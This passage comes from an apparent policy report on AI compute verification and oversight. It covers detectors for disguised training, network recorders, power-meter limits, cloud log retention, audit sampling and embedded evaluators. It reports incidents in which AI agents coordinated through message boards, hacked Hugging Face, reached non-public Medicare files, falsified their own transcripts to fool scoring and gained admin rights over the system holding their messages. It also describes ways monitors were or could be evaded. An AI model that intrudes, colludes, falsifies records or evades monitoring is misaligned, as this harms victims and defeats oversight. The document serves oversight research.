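Chips already measure their own power, temperature, memory use and data transfers. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second from nine models of Nvidia GPU, in 1,404 runs that took about 117 chip-hours. Collecting the readings didn't measurably slow the chips, but a more detailed monitoring tool they discuss makes work take 13 to 54 times as long.

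Their detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 30-second windows of readings. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector in response. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not seen that type of disguise. It caught only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases, where the training ran on a single chip and the person hiding it knew how the detector worked.

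If the detector judged 100,000 serving chips separately, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them every half minute at a 3.06% error rate. A regulator could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more disguised training. Combining readings over hours and across neighbouring chips would probably work better, because a large run has to occupy many chips for a long time.

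The more basic weakness is that software supplies the readings. A cloud customer usually can't alter the counters on a provider's machines, so a provider could start using this method fairly soon. But a developer with its own data centre could report false readings or replay old ones. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

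### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a recorder for all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The paper gives a design and estimates, but the team has not tested the recorder on hardware, so there are no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

Every outside connection passes through a gateway that overwrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, evens out the timing, and hashes the contents. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the contents. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching contents into a secure facility, similar to Shavit's trusted cluster, which re-runs the declared job to check whether it produces the same contents.

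The inspector and the operator don't have to trust the same chip. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can steer the result.

By the same arithmetic as for random visits, 3,200 random checks give the inspector a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records. But a stolen or undeclared model could be a much smaller share of the traffic. In the design's example, a cluster has 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 text fragments a second. At about 200 bytes of traffic per fragment, the cluster sends about 6,900 TB a day. A 1 TB file of weights is 0.014% of that, so if all records were the same size, 3,200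 checks on that day's traffic would have only a 37% chance of finding part of the file. The inspector would need about 16,000 checks for a 90% chance.

Some data could also still leak, because re-running a model doesn't always give exactly the same output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could smuggle out about 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days. They think exactly repeatable outputs could prevent most of this leakage.

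A more fundamental limit is that the gateway records what leaves the cluster, not the work inside it. A developer could train an undeclared model and use it only in the same data centre, for instance to do research. Detecting this would require recorders on the internal network or one of the power methods.

### What the meter needs from the developer's records

Power readings give a surprisingly poor estimate of how much computing took place. The data-centre team is sceptical about this use of meters in a second paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy that a chip spends on one operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the voltage. The same reading can therefore come from a small number of expensive operations or a large number of cheap ones. The paper derives a limit on the hidden operations that a reading leaves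 possible:

$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

$D$ is the number of declared operations, and $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy each could have used. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as cooling, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.

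The team found from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that a power reading alone can't exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure also assumes the worst value of every unknown at once, which may not be possible in practice. The team demonstrated a case of at least 0.41. If the inspector can re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions in the paper, the limit falls to 0.059.

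Even 0.059 is a lot of computation on a large cluster. At peak speed, the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples could perform about $7.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a 91-day quarter. If the same limit applied to them, 5.9% of that total would be $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough for four hidden runs of $10^{25}$ each. The reading would be precise enough to rule out a hidden run of $10^{26}$, but not to enforce the lower threshold.

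The two papers are compatible because detecting a rhythm is a different task from measuring an amount. The table shows which conclusions each instrument can support.

| Claim | Instrument | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| A large job resembling training ran at a site declared to be serving only | Facility power meter | Readings from periods known to be free of large training runs |
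| A chip did undeclared work | Current probe | The declaration and witnessed reference recordings |
| Hidden computing stayed below some amount | Power meter | The declared work, re-run under controlled conditions |
| Data leaving the cluster came from declared jobs | Network recorder | The stored contents and a secure place to re-run jobs |
| A run used the declared data and stayed below a compute threshold | None of these alone | The training records |

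A large developer may train models almost every day, so a facility meter would detect lawful and unlawful runs alike. It is most useful where all large training should have stopped, such as at a site that only serves customers or a cluster paused at a hold point. It could also show that a run started before the date in its advance notice. For most other questions, the inspector needs the developer's records too. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals and the split between training and serving reveal too little about whether a developer followed the rules. It proposes that network recorders capture enough evidence to identify every forward pass.

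### Who owns and seals the instruments

The developer shouldn't own the instrument, since its readings are meant to be independent of the developer's account. In the data-centre study, the inspector installs and owns a tamper-evident meter, while the operator controls everything behind it. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe also belongs to the auditor, but it sits next to the chip, so the auditor needs access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site. A regulator could look after one meter on a building's power supply far more easily than 100,000 probes.

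A seal can show that somebody opened the meter, but a skilled opponent might get around it, as Russian officials did with the Sochi urine bottles. The system overview therefore calls for continuous monitoring, as well as seals, to track the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cables to the instruments. Inspectors would also visit at random to examine seals and test whether sensors work as specified. The draft treats any chip that a party didn't make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. That caution suits a treaty between rival states, but a national regulator could probably accept commercial meters from an independent supplier.

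The readings need protection as well. A meter could send them, or their hashes, to the regulator each day, much as the Westinghouse fuel plant faxed its declarations to Vienna, so that nobody could later change old readings unnoticed. The regulator should also limit how long an instrument may go without recording. The 95% rule for Australian fishing cameras would allow 18 days a year without readings, which is long enough to miss a run like R1's reinforcement learning, which took less than four days.

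As with re-running, some mismatches will be innocent. The system overview warns that the instruments will deter less if operators can blame every alarm on a fault, and that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. The draft calls for both sides to agree in advance on investigation steps that end in a finding of error or malice.

Developers will worry about trade secrets, with some reason. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights or a user's text. Fast probes are the greater risk, but slower ones may be enough for monitoring, because the pair's detector worked almost as well at 1/256 of the original sampling rate. A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second reveals far less, though a rival could still learn when a big run started. The regulator could keep the full recording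 sealed on site and receive only alarms unless it opened an investigation. The design in the system overview similarly keeps all confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the monitored facility. Its target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

### From one chip to a data centre

The largest machine in any of these experiments had eight chips, while a frontier cluster may have 100,000. Only the power simulation covers a whole data centre, and its results depend on whether the simulated signals resemble real ones. The simulated training signals are based on published measurements of data centres and chips. The team devised the serving signals itself and has not checked them against real recordings. The rhythm is also hard to test on a small scale, because it changes the power of a single A100 by only about 0.4% and the deep dips appear when many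 chips wait for each other. The team plans a study with several chips and an external meter but doesn't yet have the equipment.

In a real building, the meter's readings could also be misleading. Processing a large batch of documents can produce a regular cycle in power use like that of training, and so can a chip's power management. Batteries that smooth the load for the electricity grid could hide training's cycle, in which case the regulator would need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

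Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. None of the studies lists it among the workloads, although it turned DeepSeek's base model into R1. The model spends much of a reinforcement learning run generating attempts, which looks like serving, so the detection rates for ordinary training may overstate how reliably this kind of run can be detected.

### Computing outside the monitored site

Meters and network recorders can only monitor the sites where they are installed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling the chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that the first two remain feasible as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, but finding hidden chips eventually becomes impossible. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave little paperwork.

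Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. A government with access to permits, sales records and informants could presumably find more.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the formula in the first section, 10,000 such chips running at 40% of their peak speed would complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations in 29 days. A developer could therefore train a model at the lower legal threshold in a month, using a site just too small for satellites to find reliably. R1's reinforcement learning, which used 512 chips, would have needed about half a megawatt.

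## Short-lived cloud deployments and the provider's records

An AI agent that runs for an hour on a few rented chips uses too little power to stand out on a meter. Once the customer returns the machine, an inspector has to rely on the cloud provider's log of the rental, the bill, and whatever records the customer and the operators of the websites the agent contacted chose to keep. These records expire at different times, and some are created only if the customer has turned on logging.

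### From request to deletion

Suppose a developer rents a machine with eight chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and runs an agent on it for 40 minutes. The developer already has an account, so AWS holds a name, an email address and payment details. When the developer's software requests the machine, CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records who sent the request, when, and from which internet address, along with the type of machine and the image (the master copy of the software the machine starts from). CloudTrail does this by default for every customer. Customers can't edit the entries and can see them for only 90 days.

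The machine then copies the model's weights from storage. CloudTrail records this only if the customer has turned on a more detailed, paid level of logging. Without that logging, the log shows that an eight-chip machine started at a certain minute but not which model it ran. An inspector could still identify the model if the weights were part of the image and the image still exists.

As the agent works, its software usually writes each call to a tool, such as a web search or a database query, into a transcript. If the transcript is only on the machine's disk, it disappears with the machine. AWS can also log network connections, but only on request, and that log shows addresses and amounts of data rather than contents. When the work is done, the developer's software asks AWS to delete the machine. CloudTrail records the request, and AWS erases the main disk by default.

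| Step | Record | Who holds it | Default retention on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, email address, payment details | Provider | While the account is open, then as tax and other laws require |
| Machine creation | Request, sender, machine type, image | Provider | 90 days |
| Machine use | Billed hours | Provider | About 13 months in the customer's cost tool |
| Model loading | Copying of the weights from storage | Nobody, unless the customer turns logging on | None |
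| Calls to tools | Agent's transcript | Customer | Until the disk is deleted; indefinite if sent to the AWS log store |
| Calls to tools | Visits to outside websites | The websites' owners | Set by each owner |
| Shutdown | Deletion request | Provider | 90 days |

Other providers keep their logs for different periods. Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative actions for 400 days, and customers can't turn it off. It keeps its log of who read which data for 30 days, but that log is mostly off by default. Microsoft Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days.

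A 90-day retention period is slightly too short for quarterly inspections. The visits are about 91 days apart, so the record of a 40-minute deployment made just after one visit expires about a day before the next. An inspector who comes once a year would find the creation records for only a quarter of the year's deployments. Google's 400-day retention period would cover the year between annual visits with about five weeks to spare.

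A customer can keep the AWS log for longer by copying it to its own storage, but can then delete the copy. CloudTrail can issue a signed file of hashes every hour, each file linked to the one before, much like the hash chains for training records. An inspector can use these files to detect that an entry is missing or has changed, but not to restore it. It would be simpler for a regulator to require the provider to keep the creation and deletion records for longer than the inspection interval. These are short text entries, so storing them would cost very little compared with the chips.

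### How security audits treat machines that no longer exist

Companies that buy cloud software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which presents the results of an accountant's audit against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company had suitable controls on a single date, such as 30 June. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months.

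For a Type II report, the auditor can test controls on machines that no longer exist. If the company requires someone to approve every new machine, the auditor asks for a list of all the machines created in the period, picks some, and asks to see the approval for each. For controls that operate many times a day, auditors often check 25 to 60 cases. They are also supposed to test whether the full list, called the population, is complete, for example by watching an employee run the search that produces it.

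An AI regulator could use the same method, but would need to avoid some of SOC 2's weaknesses. The audited company pays the auditor. It also describes its own controls, so if it has no rule about agents' internet access, the auditor has no such rule to test. The report comes after the audit period has ended, too late to stop anything that happened during it.

The US government requires more frequent checks under FedRAMP, the programme federal agencies use to approve cloud services. FedRAMP requires continuous monitoring, which under its established process means that providers scan their systems every month and report unresolved flaws, and an independent assessor tests a selection of controls each year. Monthly scans are not literally continuous, and they would miss nearly all machines that last an hour. A newer track, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated checks that the provider repeats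 throughout the year.

Containers are small packages of software that share a machine and may run for only minutes, so providers can't scan each one. FedRAMP guidance from 2021 has them scan the image from which the containers start instead. They may put a container into service only if they have scanned its image within the past 30 days. An AI developer could similarly have a model and its agent software tested once, record their hashes, and log those hashes with each deployment. An inspector could then confirm that 10,000 deployments ran the tested version.

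Testing the image works for finding flaws in the software, since every copy has the same ones. An agent's behaviour also depends on its task, its tools and what it finds while working, so the test reveals much less about what each copy did, and the inspector needs the transcripts to find out.

US federal agencies must keep their own logs for longer than the commercial defaults. In 2021, the White House budget office told them to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. A 40-minute deployment would then be detectable for two and a half years.

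### A sample from 10,000 deleted deployments

Suppose a developer made 10,000 deployments last year and has deleted them all. The law required it to monitor any agent with internet access, and it failed to do so in 100 of the deployments. The auditor asks for a list, draws 300 deployments at random and examines their transcripts. If the list is complete, the formula for sampling among many runs gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 100.

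The table shows what happens if the developer leaves some of those 100 off the list.

| Violating deployments left off the list | Chance with a sample of 300 | Sample of 600 | Sample of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 78% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 90 | 26% | 46% | 95% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 90 are missing, the auditor has to examine about eight times as many transcripts to have the same chance of finding a violation. If all 100 are missing, the auditor could read every transcript on the list and find nothing wrong. The developer needs to remove only 1% of the entries to do this, and a list of 9,900 looks no more suspicious than one of 10,000.

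The auditor should therefore test the list before sampling from it, using a record that the developer doesn't control. AWS gives every machine a unique ID, so a program can compare the developer's list with the provider's records in seconds and print the machines that appear in only one. If the provider can supply only paper invoices, the auditor can sample 300 of them and look for each machine on the developer's list. If the list omits 100 of 10,000 machines, this check has the same 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

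The comparison is harder when deployments share machines. A developer might run all 10,000 in containers on 50 machines that it rents for the whole year, and the provider's records would show only 50 rentals. The auditor could compare total chip-hours, but couldn't distinguish those used by 100 short deployments from idle time and failed jobs. The only full list then comes from the developer's own software, and the auditor needs that software to send each entry to an outside store as the container starts.

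### Customer identification and reports of large workloads

A provider's records are of limited use if nobody knows who the customer is. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and several researchers have proposed similar duties for cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested applying these duties only above a compute threshold, so a student renting one chip would be unaffected. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected, and it can report this without looking at the customer's data.

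The US Commerce Department proposed two rules of this kind in 2024. The January proposal would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks.

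The September proposal would have required developers and the owners of large clusters to report each quarter on training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and on clusters above $10^{20}$ operations a second, including plans for the next six months. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples has a peak speed of exactly $10^{20}$ operations a second, so one more chip would have made it subject to the rule.

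Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The reporting duties in both proposals were based on that order. The customer identification requirement was based on a January 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks, which the revocation did not affect, but the identification rule appears never to have become final.

Reports of large workloads would have helped little with short-lived deployments anyway, because an agent that runs on eight chips for 40 minutes uses about five chip-hours, while a run of $10^{26}$ operations uses about 69 million. Customer identification would have helped more, because an investigator with the internet address of a deleted machine could have asked the provider which customer had rented it, up to two years after the rental. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, and the AI incidents that became public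 in 2026 involved agents from large American companies.

Identification also fails if someone takes over another customer's machine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents routed some of their traffic through a container that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal's customer records would have led an investigator to that customer, who was a victim.

### Privacy, several providers and private data centres

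A full transcript can contain trade secrets and the personal details of anyone whose data the agent handled. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which conflicts with long retention. The regulator can ease this conflict by treating the list and the transcripts separately. An inspector needs only the customer, machine, times and hashes to test whether a list is complete, and the provider could keep those for years. The developer would keep the transcripts for a shorter period, and the inspector would open only the sampled ones, in a secure room if necessary.

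A customer can also spread its work over several providers. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations takes nearly 7 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. If each provider reported customers who reached 1 million chip-hours, the developer would need at least seven providers to stay below the limit at each, and connecting chips at seven companies would slow the training considerably. Deployments are much easier to spread because the copies don't have to exchange results. A developer could place 2,500 deployments with each of four providers and give the auditor complete lists from only three.

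To catch a developer that splits its work across cloud providers, somebody has to add up the providers' records. Each provider could report chip-hours to the regulator under the developer's project number. A developer that rents through shell companies would still appear as several customers, so providers would need to ask who owns and pays for each account, as banks do. Providers in other countries might not report at all.

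A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider, and its systems' default retention periods can be much shorter. Kubernetes, the program that many companies use to start and stop containers across a cluster, keeps its events for one hour unless the operator changes the setting. It can produce a longer audit log, but the operator has to configure one. A regulator could require such developers to keep a log that meets the cloud standard and send its hashes to an outside party each day, though nobody outside could be sure that the log included every container. Two incidents in OpenAI's research systems in the summer of 2026 show how much an investigator can learn from a developer's own records.

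### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face described many thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container or virtual machine, that an operator creates for one job. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but when it disclosed the attack on 16 July it still didn't know which model was responsible.

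OpenAI had the missing information but hadn't recognised it. Its August 2026 technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected store offline and kept its contents. It resumed the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the importance of the messages.

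A third alert came on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also recorded the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents stored their files. From these matches, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack, a week after it had ended. Neither could have done so from its own log alone, which is a strong argument for both sides keeping records.

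OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They report the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They established from the records that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also tell how the plan developed from day to day and which models took part.

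The investigators' experience supports testing the list first. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team then substantially expanded and revised its report. For instance, until the third visit, the team had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

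The team then tested the larger set much as an auditor tests a population, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if the team had found all 100 transcripts, up to about 3% of the messages could still have come from agents outside the set. The test also couldn't cover messages that agents exchanged outside the board, although the team's searches suggested that these were a small minority.

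Most of the transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because containers had reset and wiped the recent history. The team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover those with the time and computing available. The team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The team never learned why a large group of agents stopped at once early on 12 July. A log of who or what had ended each container, like the deletion records that AWS keeps, might have shown the reason.

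Some agents falsified their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scoring of their task rather than human investigators. But METR acknowledges that better falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two are describing different logs. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing, so it couldn't address the difference.

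By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, so the agents may have been able to change the messages first. METR thinks it unlikely that they did but can't rule it out. An agent's log should therefore go immediately to a store the agent can't reach.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, starting on 7 July, which matches the transcripts, since nearly all of them date from then or later. The team could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. It also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had barred even its own researchers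 from using.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), and three people could not have read them all in six days, so the team used AI agents to analyse them. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team caught those errors but expects that others remain, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis model had misled it on purpose.

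### The Medicare portal

The second incident was smaller and took much longer to find. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

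| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent gains access, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days to the email because it starts from 18 June, the date in the US. About two thirds of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access.

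Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the access "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search of old records. The evidence existed for 54 days, and without that search it could have gone unexamined until somebody deleted it. Long retention only makes detection possible, so a regulator would also have to require developers to search their records at set intervals.

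If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, the AWS default, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September. The agency was still reviewing its logs on 18 September to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. By the hearing on 6 October, a 90-day log would have reached back only to 8 July and missed the Medicare access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025.

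Searching the records also costs far more than storing them. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the hearing that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50,000 TB) of data with around 7,000 chips, at more than $500,000 a day. At the price used earlier for checkpoints, storing that much data would cost about $31 million a year, which the search costs in two months. By October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Developers could reduce the cost by searching records as they arrive, when there is less to read and the people affected can still respond.

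OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations as they run, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet without permission, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

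Stored records made that test possible, much as frozen urine samples let laboratories use new methods to retest athletes from past competitions. But OpenAI ran the test on an attack it had already studied while improving its monitoring, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. An outsider could test the system more fairly with records of incidents the monitoring team had never seen, and with ordinary records to measure how often it raises false alarms.

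## Evaluators who stay with the developer

An outside evaluator who works at the company can test its monitoring on live runs as well as old records, and doesn't have to guess when to visit. With four random visits a year, an inspector has about a 5% chance of arriving during a five-day run. An evaluator who works there Monday to Friday will be present on at least three of the five days, whenever the run starts. Some regulators already keep people on site.

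### Nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and banks

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the plant must give residents an office and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and its staff may not announce an inspector's arrival. Residents walk through the plant, read the control-room logs and attend planning meetings, so they receive information every day. The NRC normally publishes their findings each quarter. Residents have no controls of their own, and only the agency can order a shutdown.

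The rule for US slaughterhouses is stricter. Nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present, which makes the inspector's presence a hold point.

Large banks have bigger teams of examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, spend most of their time reading them, and regularly meet managers and directors. UK supervisors tend not to keep permanent desks at the banks, because they can do nearly all of this remotely. For AI too, continuous access to live records probably matters more than having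 a desk on site. Charnock and colleagues still prefer evaluators to work on site, where they can easily question staff and sensitive files can stay on the company's machines.

Resident teams can miss serious problems. In the first three months of 2012, traders at JPMorgan's London office roughly tripled a portfolio of credit derivatives that later lost at least $6.2 billion. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but a Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some of its regular reports to them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid over several years. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, but they had not found the hole when workers discovered it in 2002.

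### GovAI's design for AI developers

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its embedded evaluators have to settle, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the developer's own AI agents, limits on what those agents can reach, model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk team or senior alignment researchers |
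| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after set events, unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
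| Where do they take serious concerns? | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later also government, if the board fails to act |

The main argument for having evaluators stay continuously is that findings about a developer's systems soon go out of date. A fixed engagement is in effect one long scheduled visit. If a five-day run starts on a random day of the year, a three-week engagement has about a 7% chance of overlapping with it, and a six-week engagement about 13%. A developer that chooses the dates can avoid any overlap. Reviews triggered by events, such as a large jump in capability, depend on the developer reporting the event.

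The design is mainly for risks from AI agents that a developer uses internally. Limits on training appear only in the appendix, as one thing embedded evaluators could check in future, so the paper doesn't work out in detail how the design would apply to short runs.

METR tried a small version at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting removed the label, so the activity escaped monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found that the monitors missed subagents (agents started by other agents), a bug Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. The trial is good evidence that inside access reveals faults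 a remote tester would probably miss, and that a cooperative host can respond in the time a short run takes. It doesn't show how many faults remain, because one person examined only part of one system.

### Tests before the final checkpoint

Most outside evaluators receive a model when training is over or nearly over. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that this may be too late to detect it. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo reasons that such a model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other situations. A model could develop both traits during training. If its plans are readable on day two of a run but not on day four, an evaluator who receives the finished model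 on day six may find nothing.

Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during a run. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of a reinforcement learning stage and in more than 20% later. But that behaviour became more visible, so it doesn't show that a model's plans can become hidden. Apollo says it is very uncertain, and accepts that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access.

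Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment during training:

- In checkpoint tests, evaluators test checkpoints from partway through the run.
- In data inspections, they examine the training examples, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and the model's attempts at them.
- In process reviews, they read a log of what the developer saw going wrong and how it responded.

The process review covers how a developer responds to alarming reasoning during training, which neither the final weights nor the training data fully reveal. The developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint and add examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but many of them together could teach the model to hide its reasoning rather than change its aims.

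Developers could start immediately by running Apollo's tests on their own checkpoints and returning the results. An evaluator with direct access could follow up on surprising answers, which makes the tests more useful. For data inspections, Apollo suggests beginning with an old run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The tests and inspections can happen alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases.

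Evaluators also need terms that let them use such access properly. More than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that lists five:

- Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't make payment depend on their findings.
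- Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, which may publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions.
- They have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- They have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

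### What an evaluator could do about a five-day run

Suppose a team starts a five-day run at 6 p.m. on a Friday, on the 100,000-chip cluster from the first section. The run will take 12 million chip-hours, cost about $24 million and perform $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

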